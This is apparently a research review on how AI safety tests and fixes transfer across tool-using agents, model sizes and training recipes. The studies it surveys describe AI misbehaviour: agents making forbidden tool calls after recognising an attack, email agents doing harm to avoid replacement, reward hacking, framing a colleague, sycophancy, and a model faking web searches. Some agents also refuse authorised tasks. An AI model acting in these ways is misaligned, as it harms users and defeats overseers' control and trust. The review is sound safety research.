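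*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models from early 2026 for interactions that contained both a refusal and a forbidden tool call. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 79 percent of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call. A test that checked only the final message would have counted those interactions as safe. K-Bench avoids this mistake when evaluating unlearning because it checks every channel.

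Changing the instructions could also reverse how models ranked. When the instructions stressed safety, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73 percent of interactions and DeepSeek V3.2 in 38 percent. When they encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 16 percent and DeepSeek's rose to 50 percent. DeepSeek improved mainly by making fewer calls of every kind, which Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls 80 percent of the time, compared with 21 to 33 percent for the other models, but most of this lead also came from avoiding tools. In interactions with at least one tool call, all six models were safe only 11 to 24 percent of the time.

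### Does refusal training still help?

Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, reviewed 274 papers and concluded that a base model's safety training does not fully transfer to agents. But most of the evidence above is about how often models make unsafe calls after safety training, not how much the training reduced them. Gupta and colleagues, for example, tested each model only after its safety training, so they could not tell whether Qwen's rate of 54 percent would have been 55 or 95 percent without it.

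*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) gave three models additional refusal training that contained only text, then tested them with tools on 296 harmful behaviours that the training had not included. The share of behaviours for which the model went ahead with a tool call fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B and 54.8 in Hermes-3, but by only 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. Other runs were inconclusive, and each model was trained only once, so the paper calls text training an unreliable control over tool use. Still, these are large effects in a setting the training never covered. A developer who reads that "text safety does not transfer" and drops refusal training from an agent could make the agent much less safe.

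### Changing one part of the system at a time

An agent usually differs from a chat model in many ways at once. *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared stand-alone models with deep research agents, which plan a project, search the web over many steps and write a report. On 313 harmful requests, QwQ-32B replied without a refusal phrase 7 percent of the time on its own and 49 percent of the time inside the agent WebThinker. Measured by a judge model's verdicts, the rate rose from 0 to 42 percent. Across all seven base models, rates rose from 2–19 percent to 49–89 percent on the phrase count, and from 0–1 percent to 10–63 percent on the judge's verdicts.

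Both measures show a clear fall in safety, but they rank the models inside the agent differently. By phrase count, QwQ was the safest of the seven, with an attack success rate of 49 percent, and Qwen2.5-72B was among the worst at 77 percent. By the judge's scores, the rates were 42 percent for QwQ and 10 percent for Qwen2.5-72B. The phrase count includes useless reports among the attacker's successes.

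Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison "varies several factors simultaneously": the model's assigned role, its web access, the length of its context and its use of many steps. They therefore added these factors to QwQ in stages.

| System | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 7% |
| With a role prompt, such as "planner" | 16% |
| With web access as well | 19% |
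| With long examples as well | 23% |
| Full agent | 42% |

The paper labels all five figures as the judge's verdicts, but its main results give 0 percent for the model alone by that measure, so the first step may be larger than it looks. The last step is the largest, at 19 points, and it combines planning, repeated searching and drafting. Web access adds only 3 points. When Chen and colleagues removed retrieval from the full agent, the success rate stayed about the same, but the reports were less detailed and less usable. Both tests indicate that searching the web affects the quality of a harmful report more than whether the agent writes one.

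Testing in both directions is worthwhile because the effect of one part may depend on the others. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case, found by asking GPT-5.3 Instant the same questions through OpenAI's API, the connection programmers use, and through the ChatGPT website.

| Accuracy on SafetyBench | API | ChatGPT website |
|---|---|---|
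| Without web search | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| With web search | 80.6% | 84.4% |

The website scored 84.4 percent with search on, ahead of the API, although the API was ahead with search off. Testing each change separately would not have predicted this. Starting from the API without search, moving to the website lowered the score by 2.6 points and turning on search lowered it by 7.9, which together predict 78.0 percent for the website with search. On a second benchmark, BBQ, which tests for social bias, the API stayed ahead with and without search. Both benchmarks score answers to multiple-choice questions, and the model declined to answer only six times in 4,812 responses, so the reversal concerns knowledge of safe answers more than refusal.

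Four parts that can each be on or off give 16 possible systems. Instead of testing them all, the developer can test ten: the bare model, the full agent, the bare model with each part added alone, and the full agent with each part removed alone. If a part has about the same effect in the bare model and in the full agent, the developer can probably treat it as separate from the others. If the effects differ, the developer has to test combinations. To compare two refusal methods, the developer runs both in every system and checks whether the difference between them changes from one system to another.

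Running a model inside agent software does not always make it less safe. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses matched tasks that are either unauthorised but look routine, or authorised but look risky. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5 percent of the unauthorised actions on its own and 98.9 percent inside the coding agent Codex. Inside another agent, OpenClaw, it again blocked 99.5 percent, and it completed 36.6 percent of the authorised tasks, compared with 28.7 percent on its own. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more cautious inside DeepSeek's agent software, where it blocked 94.3 percent of unauthorised actions, up from 83.6 percent, but completed only 45.6 percent of authorised tasks, down from 55.9 percent.

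### Competing objectives or missing training

In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work on safety-trained models, and both could apply to models with tools. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and finish tasks as well as to refuse, and an agent's instructions may make the model more likely to finish a task than refuse it. The second is mismatched generalization. The model learned to use tools in many settings but learned to refuse only in chat, so it may not refuse harmful requests when it is using tools.

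If objectives compete, a model may detect the harm and carry on, and its behaviour should depend heavily on which goal the instructions stress. Cartagena and Teixeira found both. Changing the instructions shifted the share of safe interactions by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. In 222 of the 254 unsafe interactions they examined for Claude, the model identified the attack in its written reasoning before going ahead, though they sorted the interactions with a rough keyword classifier. Similarly, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on QwQ's internal states. At the writing stage, these classified the material as harmful but detected no sign of a coming refusal.

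If the training did not cover tools, their presence alone should weaken refusal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by changing the setting in steps, including one where the instructions listed the tools without telling the model to use them. Refusal fell when tools were present and fell further when the model had to act through them. The model's internal state also began to shift as soon as the tools appeared. Gupta and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation, because encouraging tool use did not widen the gap in three of their five models. But their requests with tools also named the tools to use, and the chat versions did not, so the wording, rather than the tools, could explain some or all of the gap.

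Internal measurements don't show which explanation is correct. Gupta and colleagues found that a direction in the models' activations associated with refusal was weaker in four of five models when they had tools, as we would expect under either explanation. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13 to 34 percent of unsafe calls in four models and 90 percent in Gemma, mostly because the model stopped calling tools. When the models still made a call, it was unsafe at least 80 percent of the time.

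Text-only training worked in *Before Retrieval Begins* even though it contained no tool calls, which is evidence that missing coverage is not the whole explanation. The paper proposes comparing training on text refusals, on tool decisions and on both, with equal budgets. Testing each version under neutral instructions and under instructions that encourage tool use would help separate missing coverage from competing objectives. If training on tool decisions closed the gap under both sets of instructions, missing coverage would be the likelier cause. If the gap reopened when the instructions encouraged tool use, competing objectives would still be part of the cause.

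Neither explanation applies when the harm isn't apparent from the model's input. When Chen and colleagues gave QwQ a harmful question directly, it complied about 10 percent of the time. When they gave it tasks derived from the question, of the kind an agent assigns to its planner or writer, it complied 51 to 76 percent of the time. Some of these tasks may reveal little of the original purpose. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that this problem is general, because whether an action is harmful depends on what the user authorised, and the model's input doesn't include that. It concludes that training cannot make actions safe and that developers should restrict permissions outside the model. Restricting permissions is sound advice, but the claim about training is too strong. In tests by Yang and colleagues, evidence about permission did appear as the agent worked, and several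 models blocked more than 99 percent of unauthorised actions.

### When methods change places

Very few studies seem to have trained the same model with two refusal methods and tested both versions with and without tools, and the closest comparisons vary something else. It is therefore unclear how often the method that works better without tools works worse with them.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, used two pairs of models to compare refusal training with training that aims for the most helpful answer that is still safe. The models in one pair differed only in the type of safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, were products that also differed in design, data and ability. OpenAI found generally similar patterns in both pairs, which is some evidence that a result from a controlled experiment can hold in a more realistic comparison.

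*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested two ways to make a search agent admit that a question has no answer. The developer can put an instruction in the prompt, or the search tool can return a refusal. Averaged over Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, agents declined 83.7 percent of the time with the tool's refusal and 32.3 percent with the prompt instruction. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the prompt instruction did better, at 17.3 percent against 3.2 percent. The questions were unanswerable, not harmful, and neither method involves training. But a developer who chose the tool's refusal based on the first three models would have the weaker method on the other two.

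*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) shows that four existing safety methods are too weak for long conversations, but it doesn't show that their ranking changes. Models that accept images, trained with these methods, improved to varying degrees on standard tests but consistently fell short when the harmful purpose was spread over several turns. A new method designed for such conversations did much better.

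Removing refusal training can also help one model and hurt another. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) gave authorised security tasks to standard models and to versions that other people had modified to refuse less. The modified Gemma 4 31B completed 14.0 percent of the tasks and the standard version 0.7 percent, but the modified Qwen2.5-Coder completed only 2.0 percent and the standard version 5.3 percent. Refusals alone do not explain these differences. The modified Gemma also did better on ordinary coding, so the modification, or the process of making it, probably changed more than refusal.

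### Consistency training as a remedy

Consistency training is a natural candidate for closing the gap, because it targets cases where a model behaves well in one form of a request and badly in another. An early version, BCT, records the model's replies to plain harmful requests, then trains the model to give those replies to disguised versions. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models trained this way tend to memorise the surface of the examples. In their alternative, OPCT, the model writes its own reply $y$ to the disguised request $\tilde{x}$. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees the plain request $x$, scores each word (more exactly, each token):

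$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_T$ is the frozen copy. If the model in training is more likely than the copy to write a word, $\delta_t$ is positive, and training makes that word less likely.

| Attacks that succeeded | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prepared attacks | 0% | 0% |
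| Qwen3-8B, prepared attacks | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, adaptive attacker | about 12% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, adaptive attacker | about 4% | 1% |

The two methods were almost tied on prepared attacks. The gap on Qwen3-4B appeared only when Han and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each defended model, which fits the earlier argument about adaptive attackers. On a third model, gpt-oss-20b, both methods resisted nearly all attacks. But BCT had reduced that model's accuracy to single digits on three tests of general ability and made it refuse many more harmless requests, so BCT's safety score there is partly a result of damage to the model.

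Which part of the model the training targets also matters. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), BCT raised refusal of harmful requests from 49 to 87 percent, while ordinary instruction tuning raised it to 65 percent. Three methods that enforced consistency in the model's internal activations lowered refusal to between 34 and 39 percent. On unseen questions about sycophancy, ordinary instruction tuning performed best, ahead of BCT.

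Han and colleagues tested OPCT on requests only moderately different from its training data. The 100 harmful test requests were new, but they came from the same collection as the training requests and used the same kind of disguise. The adaptive attacker was a harder test. A separate experiment on safety warnings tested subjects left out of training, and OPCT beat ordinary training on two of three models and matched it on the third. But every task was a text prompt with no tools, and the paper compared OPCT only with methods that train on fixed examples, not with preference learning or reinforcement learning.

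To apply consistency training to agents, a developer could pair a chat request that the model refuses with the same request in a setting with tools. The training would have to cover the tool calls as well as the final message. It could teach the agent only what the model already does in chat, where Qwen3-14B answered a quarter of the harmful requests. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 already fails most authorised tasks that merely look risky. Training an agent to ignore its surroundings could make this worse, so the examples would need to include cases where permission changes the right answer.

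Other developers train on tool use directly. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes AgentAlign, which combines refusals of harmful agent requests with complete, multi-step examples of harmless ones. Another method uses reinforcement learning in a simulated environment to teach an agent to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask before sensitive actions. Most of this work uses tools with explicit names and arguments. An agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing doesn't have these, so a developer would have to test it separately.

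## Results from small or specially built models

Even if a test matches the product's prompts, tools and scoring, researchers may have run it on a model that is smaller than the deployed one, was trained differently, or acquired its flaw in a different way. Such differences can change which method is best. In the K-Bench tests of unlearning, a different method performed best on each of three base models of about the same size.

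### Why researchers use substitutes

One reason researchers use small models is the cost of training. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. Few researchers could afford to train even one model the size of a leading model this way, let alone enough of them to compare methods.

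The other reason is that nobody knows exactly which flaws a leading model has. If a tool for finding hidden motives finds none, the tool may have failed or there may be nothing to find. Model organisms remove this doubt because the researchers built the flaw in deliberately.

In a selection diagram, changing the model puts the selection node on the internal state, as compression did, so reweighting the test questions cannot correct for the change. The developer has to argue that the relevant mechanisms are alike in the two models. The flaw has to work similarly in both, the method has to act on something both have, and any later training has to preserve the method's effect. The score also has to measure the same thing in both models, which it doesn't if the small one fails because it misunderstood the question. Other differences may not matter, just as most differences between rats and humans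 did not matter for aflatoxin.

The small model must also have the flaw that the method is meant to fix. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ways. The effect was weak in Qwen3-4B, so the main experiments on emergent misalignment used a model with 20 billion parameters. If a flaw appears in only 2 percent of answers, no method can lower the failure rate by more than 2 percentage points, so good and bad methods get similar results.

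### Midtraining on stories about AI

Language models are trained on a lot of text about AI, including stories about machines that deceive people. Tice and colleagues tested whether such text affects how the models behave. They trained one model on text that included about 1 percent synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. On questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, this model chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a model trained without the documents. After both models received the same further training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 9 and 34 percent.

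In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, OpenAI tested these documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. It used them in midtraining, a stage between pretraining on general text and the training that makes the model useful. One copy of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then received the same reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. None received safety training.

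| Test | Good-AI against bad-AI documents | Against no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues | Good-AI copy clearly more aligned | Untreated copy in between |
| Seven chat tests | About equal on five, and each copy ahead on one | Both copies as good or better |
| Agentic tests, such as impossible coding tasks | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

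On every chat test, the copy trained on good-AI documents did at least as well as the untreated one, but training on bad-AI documents helped about as much. Without the bad-AI copy as a control, the chat results would have looked like a success for the good-AI documents. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model. In the chat and agentic tests, further reinforcement learning also made more difference than the choice of documents, and it improved alignment on every chat test except one about blackmail.

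The effect carried over to OpenAI's model on the multiple-choice questions, though it was smaller. It disappeared when OpenAI gave the same three copies different tests, so a change in model size cannot explain why. Tice and colleagues did not run realistic agentic tests, and their small models might have shown no effect on them either.

The two studies differed in training data as well as size. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of documents, spread over pretraining and midtraining, while OpenAI used about 340 million, roughly a sixteenth as many. OpenAI acknowledges that this may have been too little, and that earlier training might have a more lasting effect.

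A different kind of midtraining did improve behaviour in agentic tests. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that discuss a model's intended principles and the reasons for them, then on conversations that follow those principles. They tested each model as a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent this. Misaligned behaviour fell from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much. OpenAI did not train its copies on such conversations after midtraining, which may be why the documents had so little effect on their actions.

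However, Li, Wichers and colleagues found that the advantage could disappear with more training. On Qwen3-32B, a rival method that trains on conversations with written reasoning caught up once it had enough examples. They warn that their method may add little when a model goes through heavy reasoning training, as OpenAI's did.

### Methods found by automated researchers

Results from small models held up better in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which reports work from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to reduce ten flaws, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Each flaw had its own target model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent proposed a training method, trained the target for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It repeated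 this for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method that closes 60, 60 and 0 percent of the gaps scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 40.

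For all ten flaws, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The researchers also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and then questions another model over several turns. The selected methods reduced the flaw in almost every comparison. They still worked when the researchers repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

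This transfer depended on using several benchmarks. When the agents had only one prompt-injection benchmark to optimise, their best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but on two others it closed the gap by only 2 percent and widened it by 12 percent. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark had the same problem. A method can exploit the peculiarities of one test even when the model stays the same, so testing on models of different sizes is not enough to check whether a result generalises.

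The study gives better evidence that the methods work than that their ranking carries over. On deception, the researchers audited four methods from different places in the ranking, with lower scores being safer. A method near the bottom scored 8.1, one at the 10th percentile 7.0, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The untrained model scored 7.5. The method near the middle was much safer than the poor ones, but the winner showed no detectable improvement over it.

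Some of the methods that improved safety may also have reduced ability. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten flaws, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them. The study rejected methods that significantly reduced ability, but its samples were so small that a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as significant.

OpenAI's study and this one do not contradict each other, because they changed different things.

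| | OpenAI | Chen, Wen and Kirchner |
|---|---|---|
| Method | One fixed set of documents | The best of many methods for each flaw |
| Training after the method | Extensive reasoning training | None |
| Model size | One size, compared with an earlier study | 2 to 7 billion parameters, then up to 4.7 times larger |
| Comparison | No documents, and documents with the opposite message | The untrained model |
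| Tests least like the training | Agentic tasks | Multi-turn audits and, for prompt injection, an agentic benchmark |

Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether their gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the step that mattered most in OpenAI's chat and agentic results. A developer who applies one of their methods at the end of training has fairly good evidence that it will help, but one who applies it earlier would need to retest the model after the later training.

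The evidence on much larger models is more limited. The agents also reduced ten flaws at once in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, but they searched on those models directly, so this result does not show transfer from small models. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65 percent, close to the released model's 72 percent. Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the experiment had no separate test like the hidden benchmarks in the main study.

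### What counts as a natural organism

The flaws discussed so far mostly arose in ordinary training. When researchers add a flaw themselves, they also choose how the model acquires it. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes between worst-case organisms, which are as hard as possible for a safety method to handle, constructed organisms, which researchers train directly to have the flaw, and natural organisms, whose flaw arises in a realistic training process. *on model organisms 1* compares engineered organisms to the disease models used in medical research and doubts that they represent a model that became deceptive on its own. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* calls for more natural organisms.

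In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute propose judging an organism's naturalness by whether it gets its flaw in roughly the way we expect a future model to. Their example is misalignment that starts with reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. Anthropic had reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks in its training then became misaligned in unrelated ways. Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce this with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters.

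The models often learned to cheat, but their wider misalignment was inconsistent. One version of Olmo 7B framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65 percent of trials on one test but was misaligned only 2.5 to 5.5 percent of the time on three others. In one setting, the largest model became less misaligned than before. Even a realistic training process can therefore produce quite different model organisms from different base models.

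### How the recipe changes what interpretability tools find

Researchers often test interpretability tools on model organisms, assuming that a tool that finds a planted flaw could also find a natural one. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the result depends on how the flaw was planted. They used seven training recipes to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that nearly all the organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. If a tool did better on one recipe than another, the reason was therefore not just that the quirk appeared more often.

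Large differences remained. One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. It identified the quirk 41 percent of the time on average in the directly trained organisms. The rate was only 16 percent in organisms that Szablewski and colleagues made by distillation, training a fresh model on the outputs of one that already had the quirk. It was 11 percent in organisms that acquired the quirk during a realistic stage of general training. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

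The ranking of the recipes from easiest to hardest usually changed with the quirk or base model, so a developer cannot correct for unrealistic training by subtracting a fixed amount from a tool's score. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on organisms made in many ways, including distilled ones. Their models had only about a billion parameters and benign quirks, so it is unknown how large the problem would be for deception in a large model.

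A model organism can also be damaged in ways unrelated to its intended flaw. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined two organisms that had learned the same false facts about baking and stated them equally often. One answered ordinary questions normally, but the other kept repeating itself. The researchers propose checking that an organism has the intended behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and otherwise writes and computes much like the original model.

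They recommend preference training with DPO over training on demonstrations, because it did less damage. They also average the organism's weights with the original model's:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{flawed}}$$

In one model organism with a planted age bias in medical decisions, the bias appeared as often at $q = 0.8$ as at $q = 1$. Lower values of $q$ brought medical accuracy and reasoning style closer to those of the original model.

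Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the organisms from the *Lottery* study and found that those with more general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words. That seems to conflict with the finding that more realistic organisms are harder to read. Both could be true if unnatural training data leaves traces that help a tool, while damage to the model garbles what the tool reads. In Wang and colleagues' own medical organisms, a closer match to the original was associated with a race bias being easier to find and a gender bias being harder to find. These are correlations, so we don't know whether repairing an organism would change what the tools find.

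### The same training can reduce or entrench a flaw

Whether a safety method helps can also depend on how the flaw works. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 organisms with four types of flaw. The table shows the average change in misaligned behaviour for two of them, BCT and ACT. BCT is the early method also used to train refusals, and ACT makes a model's internal activations consistent instead of its answers.

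| Change in percentage points (negative is better) | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on a spurious correlation | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

ACT looks slightly better than BCT on reward hacking and worse on sycophancy, although results varied widely between runs and BCT's increase in sycophancy could be due to chance. The more important finding is that ACT makes some flaws worse, which a test of reward hacking alone would not have shown.

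Earlier studies found that these methods reduce sycophancy, but they used ordinary models, whose answers to plain questions are usually sound. Africa and Mani's model organisms were already sycophantic, and their answers to plain questions often were too. BCT trains a model to repeat those answers, so it reinforced the sycophancy. A developer can check for this before training by reading a sample of the deployed model's answers to plain questions.

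Other consistency methods generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani proved that this selection increases misalignment if higher-scoring answers are more often misaligned, and reduces it if they are less often misaligned. But in their experiments, the score was mostly unrelated to misalignment. Training on a single unselected answer reduced reward hacking about as well as training on the highest-scoring one, and did not increase sycophancy. They conclude that most of the effect comes from how the model's generated answers differ overall from its usual ones, though selection seems to contribute to sycophancy.

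Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. This increase is therefore a weak reason to avoid the method in a finished chat product. The pattern for other flaws seemed to change at 70 billion parameters, where consistency training increased reward hacking instead of reducing it. Africa and Mani ran each of those experiments only once and call the result exploratory.

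### Toy models or the real thing

Researchers disagree about how much to work with very simple models. *Omniscaling to MNIST* recommends asking whether a safety idea also works on MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset from which Colored MNIST was made. An idea that works only because of some accidental feature of today's language models may fail on very different future systems. Toy experiments are also fast, and the post describes training 256 models in 15 seconds.

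In one unlearning experiment, researchers trained a digit classifier to give almost the same outputs as a model that had never seen certain digits. The classifier still learned those digits again much faster than the model it imitated learned them, so its weights must have kept some of the information. Later experiments on language models had essentially the same result.

The post calls its own rule flawed. Success on MNIST is not enough, and some good ideas would fail there because they depend on language or on abilities that only large models have. A commenter says MNIST is so easy that models can solve it with very little reasoning, so many good ideas fail on it and many bad ones succeed. The commenter would use a slightly harder dataset, which would take few extra resources.

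Other researchers prefer to work on the largest and most realistic system they can get, because a solution may depend on how large models behave and the practical experience is useful in itself. But so many things happen at once in a large system that it can be hard to tell why a method worked. For example, nobody yet knows whether OpenAI's result came from the documents, their quantity or the later training.

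The choice of test model should depend on the claim being tested. A single toy example can disprove a general rule. The digit classifier, for instance, showed that a model can behave as if it had forgotten something and still retain the information. But success in a toy model is almost no evidence of how much a method will reduce deception in a large agent, or which of two methods will reduce it more. Those claims need tests on models close to the deployed one.

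### What to hold fixed and what to vary

Before claiming that a result will transfer to a larger model, researchers should change one thing at a time:

1. **Check that there is room to improve.** Measure the flaw in both models before applying the method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner excluded benchmarks on which the untreated model scored below 5 or above 90 percent.
2. **Vary size alone.** Keep the model family, training recipe and tests the same, and use at least three sizes, because two points cannot show whether a trend is bending. Then repeat the comparison in a second family.
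3. **Vary how the flaw arose.** Keep the size and the frequency of the flaw the same, and include at least one organism that acquired it in a way the real model might.
4. **Include a dummy treatment.** Give another copy the same amount of training on similar material that should not help, as OpenAI did with its bad-AI documents.
5. **Add the later training.** If the product will go through reinforcement learning or fine-tuning after the safety method, run that step too and measure again.
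6. **Move away from the training material in stages.** Test on new questions, then in conversation, then with tools, and record where the effect disappears.
7. **Take more than the winner to the largest model.** To claim that one method is better than another, run both there. If only one run is affordable, it can show at most that the chosen method beats no method.

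## Realistic tests and models that recognise a test

A developer about to release a model can test the finished model instead of a small substitute, but cannot test it on its future traffic. Users' conversations with the previous model are a close approximation of that traffic, and OpenAI has used them to forecast how often a new model will misbehave.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

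Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in software as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
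4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and have another model count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

This has the same effect as reweighting but needs no labels, because each kind of request already appears in about its real proportion, including kinds that a benchmark's author would not have thought of.

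Williams and colleagues made forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying information removed. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they improved the procedure after the release but fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

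They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first uses Challenging Prompts, a conventional test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The test covers nine kinds of disallowed content, and they converted its scores into expected rates using data from earlier releases. The second forecast assumes that each rate will be the same as for the previous model.

When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts, the conventional test, did so in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change. The simulated rates for extremism were only about one in 100,000, so the simulation's predictions there depended on a handful of replies. Excluding the three extremism cases,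 the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

The table shows how often the simulation gave the better estimate of GPT-5.4's actual rates.

| Simulation was closer than | All categories | Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | Rate changed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging Prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| The previous model's rate | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |

Williams and colleagues found no support for their main preregistered hypothesis, that the simulation would beat the previous model's rate overall. The simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts was barely significant (p = 0.047), and they don't treat that result as confirmatory because they corrected an error after seeing the outcomes. The simulation helps most when a new model behaves differently from the old one. A developer can't know beforehand whether it will, which is a reason to run the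 simulation anyway.

### Where the errors came from

Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The procedure was better at discovering this behaviour than at predicting its rate. Applied retrospectively to GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, the search in step 3 would have found it before release.

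To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. Any difference between the rate in this test and the real rate must come from the testing software, since the model and the conversations are the same. Any difference between the rate in this test and the original forecast comes from using the previous model's conversations. The largest errors came mostly from the software. If it had copied the product perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Improving only the mix of prompts would therefore have left the main source of the largest errors in place.

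The procedure simulates one reply at a time, so it does not show how users would respond to the new model over a conversation. Like any test of limited size, it also misses very rare failures.

These forecasts compare successive models, which differ in much more than their safety training. A developer could use the same sampled conversations to compare two versions of one model that differ only in the safety method. This would show the method's effect on realistic inputs without waiting for a release.

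Conventional tests are still useful for finding and fixing known problems. OpenAI built adversarial tests from incidents involving a model that worked on long tasks, and reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production.

### Reproducing what the tools return

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and each result depends on files, servers and accounts that have since changed. The developer also cannot let an unreleased model act on live systems, because the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict.

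Williams and colleagues instead had a second model write the tool results. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5 percent when the simulator had all of them, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

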